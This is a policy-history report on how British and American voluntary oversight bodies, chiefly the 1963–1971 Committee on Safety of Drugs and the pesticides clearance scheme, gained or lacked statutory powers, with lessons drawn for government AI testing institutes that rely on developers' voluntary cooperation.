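# How voluntary scientific oversight bodies became statutory regulators, and what this suggests for AI safety institutes

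## What voluntary oversight bodies are and what can happen to them

A voluntary oversight body examines the work of scientists, doctors or companies but has no legal power to make them cooperate. Governments and professions have often created such bodies when a new technique or product raised fears of harm and no law yet dealt with it. In 1963, for instance, the British government set up a committee of medical experts to review new drugs before they went on sale, although companies did not have to submit their drugs to it. Some of these bodies later gained legal powers. Others closed, merged into larger organisations, or stayed voluntary for decades.

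Governments now oversee the most advanced AI in much the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests new models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. It can do so because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give it access to models before release under voluntary agreements, as Paul Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026. The US government's testing center, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also depends on developers' consent. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In May 2026 NIST added that companies frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what the models can do.

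A government can therefore gain a great deal from a developer's consent, but the developer can withdraw it. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November that a government relying on goodwill cannot be sure that it will see a new model before the public does, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when it judges a model less safe than the company does. Earlier voluntary oversight bodies were in the same position.

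### Statutory and non-statutory bodies

An act of a legislature creates a statutory body or gives it its powers. Ministers, an agency or a profession set up a non-statutory body without such an act, and they can change or close it without asking the legislature.

A British public body's official label does not determine whether it can compel anyone to do anything. The government's guidance page *Public bodies* lists three types of "arm's-length body". An executive agency, such as the Met Office, runs its own affairs but legally remains part of a department. A non-departmental public body is outside the department and works at a distance from ministers. A non-ministerial department, such as the Food Standards Agency, has no minister of its own.

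The more important distinction is whether the body carries out functions or only gives advice. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies* (2006) required an executive body to have its own legal identity, staff and budget. That identity can come from an Act of Parliament, a royal charter or ordinary registration as a company, so an executive body may have no statutory powers. Departments normally need legislation to set up a new executive body that will depend on continuing government money. An advisory body is much easier to create. Ministers, or officials acting for them, appoint outside experts, write terms of reference and assign some civil servants to support the members. The Cabinet Office's *Classification Of Public Bodies* describes even smaller groups, such as taskforces, working groups and expert committees, that sit inside a department and fall outside the formal system. It also describes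 the statutory office holder, a single post that legislation creates to carry out public functions.

How a body can be closed depends on how it was created. Ministers can close a non-statutory body themselves, though their department must first consult the Cabinet Office. If an Act created the body, they need Parliament's approval. The Public Bodies Act 2011 made this easier for a long list of bodies by letting ministers abolish or merge them through secondary legislation. After a public consultation, ministers could do this with an order approved by both Houses, without taking a full bill through Parliament.

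The Act grew out of a 2010 review of more than 900 bodies, which kept a body at arm's length only if it did technical work, needed political impartiality or had to establish facts independently. According to the UK government's *Post legislative scrutiny of public bodies act 2011*, ministers planned to abolish 199 bodies, merge 120 and substantially reform 176. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Reform Programme Update* (2015) reports that by December 2015 more than 190 had been abolished and more than 165 merged into fewer than 70. A government with a majority in the Commons can therefore still abolish, merge or reform a British body set up by statute, but ministers must make their case in Parliament and win a vote.

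In the United States, the legislature has more control. Congress creates federal agencies, defines their work and funds them, and the Supreme Court calls agencies "creatures of statute" that have only the authority Congress has given them. But many offices inside those agencies have no statute of their own, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025). Department heads create them under a general law, the "housekeeping statute", which lets them make rules for running their departments, together with laws that let them delegate work to subordinates.

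An office of this kind can hold real power even without a statute to secure its position. The Secretary of Labor set up an Administrative Review Board to give final rulings on whistleblower appeals. Congress did not create the board, but a federal appeals court upheld it because the secretary had lawfully delegated the secretary's own powers to it. An official who delegates power this way can generally take it back or give it to another office.

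The same logic applies to closure. A president may abolish an office that a president established but may not override an act of Congress, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The President's Reorganization Authority*. This was tested in 1973, when President Nixon asked for no further money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, a grant-making agency that Congress had created, and its head told grant holders to start winding down. A federal court in Washington stopped the closure, holding that an official whose job was to carry out a programme had no power to end it while Congress required it to continue.

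Few such cases exist, partly because people who object to a reorganisation often struggle to show that they have the right to sue. Legal protection worked in 1973 because a court enforced it in time, but a more recent episode suggests that a statute may not be enough to protect an agency. In February 2025 the Congressional Research Service concluded that the president could not abolish the US Agency for International Development without Congress, as The Hill reported in *Trump 'does not have the authority to abolish' USAID*. By July the administration had nevertheless moved the agency's remaining programmes into the State Department.

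### Legal powers and their substitutes

A regulator may hold four kinds of legal power, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees safety at work, has all of them. An information power is a right to demand documents, data or access. The Executive's inspectors, for example, can require employers to produce records and answer questions. An inspection power lets officials enter and examine premises. Under a licensing power, no one may carry out an activity without the regulator's approval, and contractors need the Executive's licence for the most dangerous work with asbestos. Sanctions punish or stop those who break the rules. The Executive's inspectors can halt dangerous work on the spot, and the Executive can prosecute.

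These powers do different jobs, and a body may need one long before another. Information powers let the overseer find out what is happening. Licensing puts the burden of delay on the applicant, who must wait and produce evidence, whereas without it the overseer must find the problem and act. Recent proposals for AI in Britain include several powers at once. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the absence of a statutory right of access to models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to restrict or halt deployment. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, called in July 2026 for a regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harm.

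A voluntary body has none of these powers, but it usually has some influence, most directly through research funding. When the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for genetic engineering in 1976, universities that took its grants had to follow them or risk losing the money. Private companies that took no grants faced no such penalty, because funding conditions only affect those who want the funds.

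Voluntary bodies can put pressure on individuals through their professional standing. A doctor who ignores the view of a medical royal college may lose the respect of colleagues and the patients they refer. This pressure is strong in a small profession whose members know one another, but weak against an outsider or a commercial firm with its own investors. A body can also bring in public pressure by publishing the names of those it has approved, so that readers notice who is missing, though this works only if people read the list.

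Purchasers can come close to forcing firms to accept oversight. If hospitals, shops or police forces buy only from approved suppliers, a firm that refuses oversight loses its market even though it has broken no law. British police forces, for example, could require forensic laboratories to hold a recognised accreditation before giving them work. This approach depends on buyers being few, organised and willing to pay more for approved suppliers.

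An industry may also accept voluntary rules because it expects a stricter law if it refuses, and a government may make that threat openly. The threat loses its force if years pass without a bill. It can also work against the voluntary body, because a scheme that runs smoothly gives ministers a reason not to legislate.

All these means are weak against hold-outs, the firms or practitioners who refuse to follow a scheme that others accept. A single hold-out may do harm directly. It may also gain a commercial advantage, which gives the firms that comply a reason to ask for a law that binds everyone.

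### Club regulation

For a long time, experts in Britain normally governed themselves, and few people in government saw this as temporary. The historian Duncan Wilson calls this "club regulation" in *The Making of British Bioethics* (2014), borrowing the term from the political scientist Michael Moran. Officials and leading professionals often shared an education and a social world. They settled matters informally and in private, and they assumed that only doctors and scientists were competent to judge their peers.

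A profession could also regulate itself under a statute, and the statute could protect its independence as well as limit it. Parliament created the General Medical Council by statute in 1858 to keep the register of qualified doctors, but for generations doctors ran it and decided what counted as misconduct.

Wilson shows that British doctors kept oversight of medical research within their profession even when criticism led to more of it. In 1967 the physician Maurice Pappworth published *Human Guinea Pigs*, which accused British researchers of dangerous experiments on patients who had not properly agreed to them. The Royal College of Physicians responded by recommending that hospitals have other doctors review research proposals.

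The habit weakened in the 1980s. Ian Kennedy, an academic lawyer, argued in his 1980 BBC Reith Lectures that outsiders should help set the standards for medicine. Wilson links the success of such arguments to politics as well as ethics, because the decade's Conservative governments distrusted professional privilege and wanted public services to answer to the people who used them. Some doctors and scientists also came to welcome outside scrutiny, since it could reassure a public that no longer took their word for it.

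How useful the British cases are as a guide today depends partly on when they happened. The voluntary schemes for medicines and pesticides operated when club regulation was at its strongest, and the firms dealt with officials they knew well. The later bodies for embryo research, forensic science and animal-to-human transplants had less established trust to rely on. American bodies differed from the start because federal agencies relied more on their power to give or withhold grants than on shared background.

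### Four outcomes

Each body or scheme ended, or has so far ended up, in one of four ways.

- Conversion means that the voluntary body or scheme receives legal powers, or that a new statutory body takes over its work. In Britain the Voluntary Licensing Authority, which approved IVF clinics from 1985, gave way in 1991 to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, whose licence every clinic needed by law.
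- Absorption means that the work passes to an existing department or regulator and the body ceases to exist separately. Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which reviewed genetic engineering experiments from 1976, handed its work in 1984 to a committee under the national health and safety authorities.
- Closure means that the body ends and nobody takes on its work as a whole. The US Justice Department let the National Commission on Forensic Science expire in 2017, four years after founding it.
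- Continuation without powers means that the body survives on the old footing. The US National Institutes of Health kept a committee on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, for more than forty years, and Congress never passed a law to govern that research.

A body can move from one category to another over time. From 2008, the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales could publish standards but not enforce them. Anyone classifying the office in 2015 would have called it a case of continuation, but Parliament gave it legal powers in 2021.

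Becoming a statutory regulator is not always a success, since the new law may give the regulator narrower duties than its voluntary predecessor had taken on. A committee may also close without having failed, because the danger it watched for turned out to be small. A body absorbed by a regulator may gain power through it, or its staff may disperse and its purpose may be lost.

### The questions and the choice of cases

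To compare bodies that dealt with matters as different as weedkillers and embryos, it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. Who set it up, and what problem were they trying to solve?
2. What could it actually do, by law or by other means?
3. Who complied, and what did they gain by it?
4. Who refused, and what happened to them?
5. What led to the change in its status, if there was one?
6. What did the law then add that the voluntary arrangement had lacked?

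The fourth question is often the most informative, because no one can tell what a scheme can withstand until someone defies it. The fifth needs care because politicians like to present a law as the answer to a scandal, even when the draft had sat in a department for years before the scandal gave it parliamentary time. The sixth guards against assuming that a statute changed everything. In some fields, the statute mainly wrote down what most firms already did and extended it to the few that did not.

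The cases come from medicines, pesticides, genetic engineering, IVF, forensic science, animal-to-human transplants and data ethics. In each field, a body began without legal power over the people it oversaw. It also had to judge technical work that those people understood at least as well as it did, as a government office does when it tests a company's AI model. Self-regulation in fields such as advertising or the press lacks this second feature. The cases are all from Britain or the United States because those two countries run the AI testing bodies whose future is in question. Most are British because British governments used voluntary bodies so freely.

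The cases in this report are likely to overrepresent bodies that became regulators, because historians and parliamentary committees write about bodies that mattered, and a body is more likely to seem important if a law followed it. Many advisory committees met for a few years, stopped, and left far fewer records. The number of non-departmental public bodies in Britain fell from over 2,000 in 1979 to 237 in 2020, and the number of advisory bodies fell by well over 90%, according to the Institute for Government's *Public bodies reform*. Most of those committees never oversaw a science or an industry, and some of their work surely continued under another name. Even so, the figures suggest that a typical non-statutory committee was far more likely to disappear than to become a regulator. The cases can show how conversion happens and what prevents it, but the share of them that ended in conversion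 is a poor guide to the odds for any new body.

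## The UK Committee on Safety of Drugs, 1963–1971

Until the 1960s a company could sell a new medicine in Britain without showing anyone outside the firm that it was safe. Parliament had passed laws on medicines since the mid-nineteenth century, but each was aimed at a particular abuse. The earliest dealt with poisons and the conduct of pharmacists (Fitzgerald 1998, *The Regulation of Medicinal Products*). The Therapeutic Substances Act 1925, which came closest to modern drug control, required manufacturers to have a licence to make vaccines, sera and a few other products whose purity or strength chemists could not test. The list grew when antibiotics came into use, but most new drugs still needed no licence.

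Edith Pitt, a junior health minister, told MPs in June 1962 that the manufacturer judged how much safety testing those drugs needed before sale (Hansard, 1962, the official record of Parliament). Each doctor then judged whether to trust a drug enough to prescribe it. Ministers would need a new law to do more. Officials were already considering one. In 1959 the Home Office and the Ministry of Health had set up a working party to review the law on medicines. It reported to the Minister of Health in July 1962, but the government did not publish the report.

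By then thalidomide had made the gap notorious. The German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and the Distillers Company sold it in Britain from 1958 as Distaval. Its promoters described it as entirely safe for the discomforts of pregnancy, according to *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age*. In 1961 two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, linked it to severe limb deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it. Distillers withdrew it that December. According to Fitzgerald, children born with thalidomide injuries numbered more than 10,000 worldwide and 450 in the United Kingdom.

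Distillers had not obviously skipped a step in testing the drug. According to Pitt, scientists had tested it carefully on animals, and doctors independent of the company had run the clinical trials. Pitt had no figures when an MP asked how many of the trial patients had been pregnant. Experimenters reproduced the deformities in an animal, the rabbit, only after the withdrawal.

### A committee before a law

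In August 1962 the government's standing medical advisers formed a joint sub-committee under Lord Cohen of Birkenhead to recommend what to do. In November it gave interim advice that firms should keep testing their own drugs and that an expert body should review their evidence. The full report of March 1963 proposed that this body start work without legal powers. Cohen and the majority did not consider this a permanent solution. They called legislation urgent, but expected it to take a long time because it would mean reviewing the whole law on medicines.

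The only two pharmacists in the group, John Grosset and the MP Sir Hugh Linstead, dissented. They objected that some firms might not co-operate and that the sanctions would be few and weak. They feared the public would get the "appearance of safety without the reality", and they knew of no comparable country that had managed without a statute. They also listed eight things a voluntary scheme could not do, including controlling how firms made, labelled and packed their drugs, and stopping a firm from winning clearance for one use and then promoting the drug for another.

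Ministers sided with the majority. On 4 April, Lord Newton, for the government, told the Lords that the industry and the medical profession had promised to co-operate and that safety should not wait for a large and complex bill (Hansard, 1963). Six days later the Labour peer Edith Summerskill called the plan a "miserable little mouse" and just what the drug industry wanted. Newton replied that the dissenters' route would mean still more delay (Hansard, 1963). In the Commons, the Minister of Health, Enoch Powell, answered "No" when Labour's health spokesman, Kenneth Robinson, asked him to hold off until MPs had given their views (Hansard, *Safety of Drugs Report*).

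Powell chose Sir Derrick Dunlop, a professor of therapeutics at Edinburgh, as chairman. Ministers established the Committee on Safety of Drugs in June 1963, and it began full operation on 1 January 1964.

### How a drug went through the committee

Under its terms of reference, the committee could "invite" a manufacturer to send whatever reports the firm thought fit, consider them and give advice, but it could not demand anything. In practice, a new drug went through four stages.

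1. **Toxicity data.** The firm tested the substance on animals, and sometimes on healthy volunteers, and sent the committee the results with details of the drug's chemistry and pharmacology. A sub-committee on toxicity considered whether the firm should do further tests.
2. **Clearance for clinical trials.** If the evidence satisfied the committee, it advised that doctors could try the drug on patients. The doctor in charge of a trial remained responsible for those patients.
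3. **Clearance for marketing.** The firm returned with the trial results. The committee weighed the drug's safety and efficacy (whether it worked) against its intended use, and could clear it, clear it with precautions or restrictions, or advise against selling it. One sub-committee handled trials and efficacy until 1967, when the committee merged it with the toxicity group because their work overlapped.
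4. **Reports of adverse reactions.** Once the drug was in general use, a third sub-committee gathered reports of suspected harm from doctors and dentists.

The last stage had no sizeable British precedent. In 1964, after consulting the British Medical Association, the committee wrote to every doctor and dentist and enclosed reply-paid yellow cards for reporting any suspected reaction. The scheme went into full operation in 1965. A card recorded only a suspicion, and Robinson, by then Minister of Health, cautioned in Hansard (1965) that such reports were not a reliable guide to risk until investigated. When a pattern emerged, the committee wrote to doctors or sent them a leaflet.

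| Year | Applications for trials or marketing | Adverse reaction reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 600 | – |
| 1965 | 874 | 4,000 |
| 1966 | 908 | 2,600 |
| 1967 | 765 | 3,500 |
| 1968 | 791 | 3,446 |
| 1969 | 848 | 4,463 |
| 1970 | 714 | 3,601 |
| 1971 (applications to August) | 554 | 2,837 |

The figures come from the annual reports that Fitzgerald compiled. The committee complained repeatedly of "gross under-reporting", and the second column supports this complaint, since the number of cards barely grew while the number of new drugs in use rose every year. Even so, Fitzgerald considers the yellow card the committee's most important achievement. The medicines regulator still runs the scheme, and patients and carers can now report too, as *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports* describes.

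Dunlop kept the procedure informal. A few full-time doctors, known as assessors, read the submissions. Most of the assessors had worked in industry. If something looked wrong, an assessor telephoned the firm's medical director without waiting for the committee to meet. An admiring column in *The Spectator*, *Red taping drugs* (1970), put the average time for a marketing decision at under three months.

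The Conservative MP Maurice Macmillan later compared this with the United States, using figures he admitted might not be exact. He said that in 1964 Dunlop's 25 staff had dealt with 602 submissions, while the 608 staff of the US Food and Drug Administration's Bureau of Medicine had dealt with 500, usually taking two to three years over each. The comparison probably exaggerates the British advantage. About nine in ten British submissions in 1969 and 1970 were reformulations or mixtures of established drugs, according to Hansard's *Drugs Committee on Safety*, and these would normally need less scrutiny than a new substance. The two counts are comparable only if the American caseload had a similar mix.

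### Why firms complied

Before the committee began work, two trade associations, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry and the Proprietary Association of Great Britain, promised that no member would put a new drug into clinical trials or on sale without the committee's approval. Dunlop recalled that in the emotional atmosphere after thalidomide, the firms were quite glad to share responsibility for safety with an independent body. He said they kept the promise loyally.

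Powell expected firms to comply because doctors would enforce the scheme, which he told MPs had "very effective teeth" (Hansard, 1963). He said no consultant would run a trial that the committee had not cleared. Nearly all new drugs were available only on prescription, and he thought hardly any doctor would prescribe one against the committee's advice, so a firm that defied it would have almost nobody to sell to. If a firm tried to sell a new drug over the counter instead, he expected pharmacists to refuse to stock it until the committee had reported.

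A firm that ignored the committee therefore broke no law, but it risked losing customers and confidentiality. The committee kept submissions and rejections confidential, but if a firm marketed a drug without clearance, ministers could tell the public. Robinson called this "a very powerful sanction" (Hansard, 1965) when answering a question about ten drugs that the committee had recently rejected. As far as the committee knew, none of them had gone on sale. The Spectator thought that firms also considered the risk of legislation, since open defiance would have forced the government to bring in a bill.

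Few firms are known to have broken the voluntary arrangement. By July 1965 the committee had told Robinson of five drugs, from five different makers, that seemed to have gone on sale without clearance. Hansard (1965) records that he attributed all five cases to misunderstanding. The committee had since cleared three of the drugs, and the makers were no longer marketing the other two. Robinson declined to name the firms, so he did not use the sanction he had praised that February. Fitzgerald counts only three cases between 1964 and 1971 in which the committee reported a firm to ministers. Her count relies on annual reports from the later 1960s onwards, so these cases may be separate from Robinson's five. Even if they are, the total is eight, against more than 6,000 applications.

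Of the 6,054 applications, the committee approved 4,935 and refused 254. Firms withdrew or did not proceed with another 621, and 244 were still waiting when the scheme ended. The committee thus refused about one in twenty of the applications it decided, but many of those that lapsed were in effect refusals. In 1969, among reformulations and mixtures, the committee rejected 31 and firms withdrew 29, while 75 more stalled, generally because the firm could not produce adequate evidence when asked. If all lapsed applications count as failures, about 15% of the applications no longer pending failed.

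R. D. Mann, quoted by Fitzgerald, argued that unless the committee was grossly over-cautious, its refusals had protected the public and proved the need for outside scrutiny. That is plausible, though nobody can say how many of the 254 drugs would have hurt people. Dunlop thought refusals were a minor part of the work and gave more weight to persuading firms to change their plans, tone down their claims or warn doctors. Sir Keith Joseph, the Secretary of State for Social Services, gave some support to this view in Hansard (1972). He said that in the previous five years neither the committee nor its successor had needed to recommend that a firm withdraw a product completely. Firms had accepted every restriction and warning the committees proposed, he said, and had taken some products off the market after informal talks with the staff.

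### What the committee could not do

The Committee on Safety of Drugs' terms of reference included taking efficacy into account, but in its reports the committee listed efficacy among the matters over which it had little or no control. A separate committee graded branded medicines by their value to patients. Lord Taylor, a doctor, explained the grades to the House of Lords and added that drugs with the lowest grades could still sell well for a time (Hansard, 1964).

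The committee also did not examine medicines already on sale before 1964, only those that firms proposed to introduce. It had little say over labels.

Firms outside the two associations had promised nothing. Taylor had warned in 1963 that a voluntary scheme would penalise good companies, which paid for proper testing, and favour bad ones. In May 1965 an MP raised the case of firms that hoped to use sections of the Patents Act 1949 to supply other companies' patented drugs but lacked the facilities or experience of established makers. Robinson replied that he was considering what checks the new legislation should include (Hansard, 1965). He never said whether the five makers of 1965 belonged to the associations. If Dunlop was right that members kept their word, either some of the five did not belong or the lapses were mistakes.

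Powell told MPs that the scheme, whether statutory or voluntary, would probably not have stopped thalidomide. He pointed out that the drug had gone on sale in Canada, Norway, Sweden and Denmark, all of which controlled medicines by law. Robinson countered that the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the market in the United States. The yellow card was the part of the British scheme that most directly addressed Powell's point, since doctors could use it to report dangers that tests had not revealed.

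### The Medicines Act 1968

Robinson had said in 1963 that no Labour government would settle for less than statutory control. Labour won the October 1964 election and he became the minister responsible, but no legislation followed for some time. When asked in April 1966 when he would strengthen the committee's powers, he said that legislation would come "when Parliamentary time permits" and that meanwhile the voluntary scheme had everyone's co-operation (Hansard, 1966). The committee also wanted a law, and said in its report for 1965 that although the lack of statutory powers had not hampered it, Parliament ought to make the arrangements permanent.

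In May 1965 the government had also set up an inquiry under Lord Sainsbury into the drug industry's relationship with the National Health Service. The campaign group Social Audit notes that its report came out in September 1967. The report influenced the argument about who should hold the new powers, but it did not prompt the legislation, because Robinson had already completed his own White Paper on medicines when he received it. Sainsbury wanted an independent Medicines Commission that would advise on licensing and have executive powers in some other matters. Robinson told MPs that people who made binding decisions about medicines should answer to Parliament. His bill, which he introduced in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Medicines Bill*, therefore made ministers the licensing authority and gave the Commission a mainly advisory role.

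The bill received Royal Assent on 25 October 1968, and licensing began on 1 September 1971. Much of the old system carried on. Dunlop became chairman of the Medicines Commission. A new expert body, the Committee on Safety of Medicines, took over the old committee's work, including the yellow cards. Firms had to turn their 244 pending submissions into applications under the Act. The National Archives holds the two committees' files in a single series from 1963 to 1976. Robinson had promised that the staff who advised the experts would also handle licences and would go on dealing with companies directly and informally.

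The two dissenting pharmacists had asked for most of what the Act added. Selling a new medicine without a product licence became an offence, and a trial on patients needed a certificate. Manufacturers and wholesalers also needed licences, so control extended to how firms made and stored drugs. The licensing authority had to consider efficacy and quality as well as safety, although Robinson stressed that a drug did not have to be better than its rivals. Advertisements had to match the licence, so a firm could not get a drug approved for one use and promote it for another. Officials gained powers to enter premises.

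The Act also gave companies more ways to contest a rejection. Under Dunlop, a company whose drug was rejected could only argue its case with the committee. The Act gave it a hearing before the experts advised refusal and a further appeal to the Medicines Commission, and it could go to the High Court on points of law.

Regulation of older medicines changed least. Their makers could get "licences of right" for products already on the market, and thousands of these products stayed in use without a new review. One was Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test that some people suspected of harming unborn children. The health department did not set up a committee to assess old drugs until 1975, after a European directive, and the committee finished in 1990, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*.

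### Whether the voluntary years helped or delayed the law

Powell predicted in 1963 that the eventual statute would be sounder for having a working scheme behind it. Five years later Robinson, who had attacked that scheme, agreed. He told the Commons that a bill introduced four years earlier would have been "a less good Bill", because Dunlop's committee had shown how much flexibility the system needed. His earlier opposition makes this strong evidence, but the argument also gave him an excuse for taking more than three years to produce a bill.

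His remark concerns the quality of the law. It is harder to show that the voluntary scheme made the law easier to pass. The bill did pass easily, and Macmillan, speaking for the Conservatives, accepted its aims. But much of the support for statutory control predated the committee. In 1963 Robinson told MPs that more than one leading manufacturer favoured it, and Cohen's majority called for a law in the same report that proposed the voluntary scheme. The scheme's success also gave critics their best arguments against the bill. Macmillan cited Dunlop's small staff and quick decisions to argue that the new machinery was too bureaucratic, and The Spectator asked why the government was changing something that worked. Hartley and Maynard (1982) still discussed returning to a voluntary scheme like Dunlop's, in a study for the Office of Health Economics, a research body that the industry's association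 had founded.

The evidence that the committee delayed legislation is more direct. The minister had the officials' review of the law in July 1962, and Robinson complained in May 1963 that a bill could already have been in draft. Once in office, he cited the working scheme as one reason the law could wait. Thalidomide had created pressure for stricter drug laws in both the US and Britain. Congress tightened the US law almost at once, but in Britain the committee relieved much of the pressure.

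Four years passed between the White Paper and the first licences, partly because officials had to consult widely on the details. At that pace, a White Paper in 1963 would have led to licensing in about 1967, and ministers would have needed a temporary arrangement until then. The voluntary scheme may therefore have delayed licensing by about four years. The delay probably mattered little for new prescription drugs from established companies, which were already submitting their products and taking the committee's advice. It mattered more for labelling, advertising and manufacturing standards, and for firms that had never joined the associations, because the committee had little or no influence in those areas.

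## The UK Pesticides Safety Precautions Scheme, 1957–1986

Britain's voluntary scheme for pesticides began six years before the one for medicines and ended fifteen years after it. Although nearly every large firm followed the pesticides scheme, a law eventually replaced it.

In the early 1940s companies could sell pesticides to farmers without safety tests. A voluntary scheme introduced in 1942 approved products that worked and did not damage the crop, but it did not consider the safety of the people who sprayed them. Between 1946 and 1950 seven British farm workers died of poisoning after spraying cereals with the chemical DNOC, according to Russell's *Participation in the Development of UK Regulatory Policy for Pesticides* (1992), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with the officials involved. The government asked Professor Solly Zuckerman to lead a working party on the danger to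 workers. Its first report led to the Agriculture (Poisonous Substances) Act 1952, which required protective clothing for work with the most toxic products. The Act also limited the hours people could spend on such work, according to *The real organic revolution*, a short history from the British Crop Protection Council (BCPC).

Parliament had now protected workers but had not regulated the pesticides themselves. In 1953 Zuckerman's group pointed out that a firm could put a new compound on the market without telling any official body, and that officials had no means of learning how widely farmers used it. The group wanted firms to notify the government of new products and supply toxicity data, which a standing committee of experts would review. It kept statutory powers in reserve, and in 1955 it decided that the government did not yet need them. The new advisory committee negotiated terms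 with the insecticide makers' trade association, and the two sides tried them out for two years. In 1957 they formalised the arrangement in what Russell calls a two-page gentleman's agreement, the Notification of Pesticides Scheme, which they later renamed the Pesticides Safety Precautions Scheme.

### How a pesticide was cleared

A firm that wanted to sell a new pesticide, or an old one for a new use, sent the Ministry of Agriculture details of the product's chemistry, how it worked, how long it persisted and what it broke down into. A scientific sub-committee studied the data and compared the substance with related compounds. It could advise that the product was too hazardous, or suggest a provisional clearance while the firm ran more field tests. If the evidence satisfied officials, they cleared the product and agreed with the firm on the precautions for the label. They could reopen the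 decision when new evidence appeared. The scheme received about 50 notifications a year from 1957 to 1960 and 80 in 1961 (Hansard, 1962).

The trade associations made notification a condition of membership, and their members had several reasons to accept it. Once a product was cleared, a firm could seek approval for it under the separate scheme that assessed effectiveness, whose annual list was farmers' main source of advice on what to buy. The rules also shielded members from cheap foreign competition, because no member would handle an imported product that had not gone through the same process. The ministry also promised to keep each firm's data confidential and to use it only when considering that firm's own notification.

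Nothing in the scheme bound farmers. The label told them how to use a product safely, and officials relied on them to follow it.

### Aldrin, dieldrin and the bird deaths

The scheme's first serious test concerned insecticides that farmers already used widely. Farmers sowed cereal seed coated with aldrin, dieldrin or heptachlor, three long-lasting insecticides that protected it from pests such as wireworm and wheat bulb fly. Birds ate the coated grain and died. On 1 June 1961 the Minister of Agriculture, Christopher Soames, told MPs that his ministry was surveying unusual bird deaths across the country and had not yet decided whether restrictions were necessary (Hansard, 1961).

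He announced restrictions on 3 July. By 12 July, according to Hansard (1961), the makers of the dressings, the merchants who applied and sold them, and the farmers who sowed the seed had all promised the government not to use the chemicals on grain sown in spring, when most of the deaths had occurred. Farmers could still use them in autumn and winter where wheat bulb fly threatened the crop. Agreement was probably easier because each group gave up little and the manufacturers kept most of their market.

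The following April, Soames reported a marked reduction in bird deaths. He added that about half the bodies examined so far contained no trace of the chemicals (Hansard, 1962). The ministry that had negotiated the agreement also counted the deaths, and it relied on people reporting dead birds, so the fall is weak evidence of how many farmers complied, though it is better evidence that the agreement changed what happened in the fields. Some MPs wanted more, including Sir Godfrey Nicholson, who called a "voluntary ban" a contradiction in terms. Soames answered that using the chemicals in autumn did little harm to wildlife and benefited farming considerably (Hansard, 1962).

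The episode also changed what firms had to submit. A speaker in BCPC's *British Insecticide and Fungicide Conference 1961 Session I* (1961) said the scheme now required data on wildlife, though he thought only general use could show whether a new chemical was a hazard. Officials therefore needed to be able to review a product after clearing it. They did so again in 1964, when the advisory committee found residues of the persistent insecticides in the food groups it examined. The committee recommended further limits on aldrin and dieldrin, including an end to their use in sheep dips, fertiliser mixes and amateur gardening. Manufacturers later co-operated in phasing out certain uses of this family of chemicals.

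### The bill that ministers dropped

Pesticide manufacturers were among the first to ask for a law. In the early 1960s, their association had to discipline members who could see non-members profiting from cheap imports that had not been cleared. If it punished its members, small firms outside the association could take their business. A statute would bind every firm and make the government responsible for enforcement. The association also expected its working relations with officials to continue much as before.

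The Minister of Agriculture acknowledged in 1964 that the scheme was under increasing strain and asked the advisory committee to consider legislation. In 1967 the committee recommended compulsory licensing, mainly because no voluntary scheme could be sure of catching every import. The government accepted the advice in principle and drafted a bill in 1968. The bill was ready by 1971, but in April 1972 the minister, James Prior, told MPs that the scheme was working so effectively that legislation was "not at present required" (Hansard, 1972).

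Russell gives several reasons for the reversal. Uncleared imports had become rare, conservationists had less to complain about as the use of persistent insecticides declined, and a new Conservative government disliked regulation. The Medicines Act may also have made statutory control look rigid. On this account, demand for a law rose and fell largely with the trade in cheap imports, which the scheme had never been able to stop.

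When imports became a problem again in the mid-1970s, the ministry suggested that the industry regulate itself. In 1978 manufacturers, merchants and spraying contractors set up the British Agrochemical Supply Industry Scheme, known as BASIS. Distributors who registered with it promised to handle only cleared products and not to supply unregistered dealers. From January 1979 members of the manufacturers' association, by then called the British Agrochemicals Association, would supply only registered distributors. Any dealer who sold an uncleared product risked losing access to nearly all other pesticides, since the association's members accounted for over 95% of British sales. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, concluded in 1979 that the arrangement made the case for a statute less pressing.

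### The boycott and European law

In 1981 some pesticides became much cheaper on the continent than in Britain. Brokers and farmers began to import them, and many were identical to products that the scheme had already cleared. Some had been made in Britain and exported. The importers could not get clearance because the ministry would not use the original maker's data to approve another company's product, even after the patent had expired, so an importer would have had to repeat the tests. Makers could also obstruct a claim that two products were identical by denying that the import was theirs.

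BASIS tried to enforce the rules. Its staff made 42 visits to look for uncleared stock, and in December 1982 it suspended five firms for 90 to 180 days and asked manufacturers not to supply them. Meanwhile, complaints had reached the European authorities, although accounts differ on whether they came from the firms or the National Farmers' Union.

The European Commission objected to the ministry's conduct as well as the industry's. Britain had joined the European Economic Community in 1973, and the Community's founding treaty barred member states from restricting imports from one another except on grounds such as health. The Commission argued that refusing to clear a product known to be identical to an approved one restricted trade more than health required. The treaty also prohibited agreements between companies that restricted competition, and the Commission thought the refusal to supply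 unregistered dealers was such an agreement. BASIS had asked for an exemption in June 1982. In February 1983 the Commission instead sent the manufacturers' association a formal objection, which raised the prospect of fines of up to 10% of annual turnover.

The risk of a fine led the association to tell its members to stop acting against firms that broke the BASIS code, although Britain's Office of Fair Trading had seen no breach of domestic competition law and no court ever ruled on the matter. About 50 companies then left BASIS.

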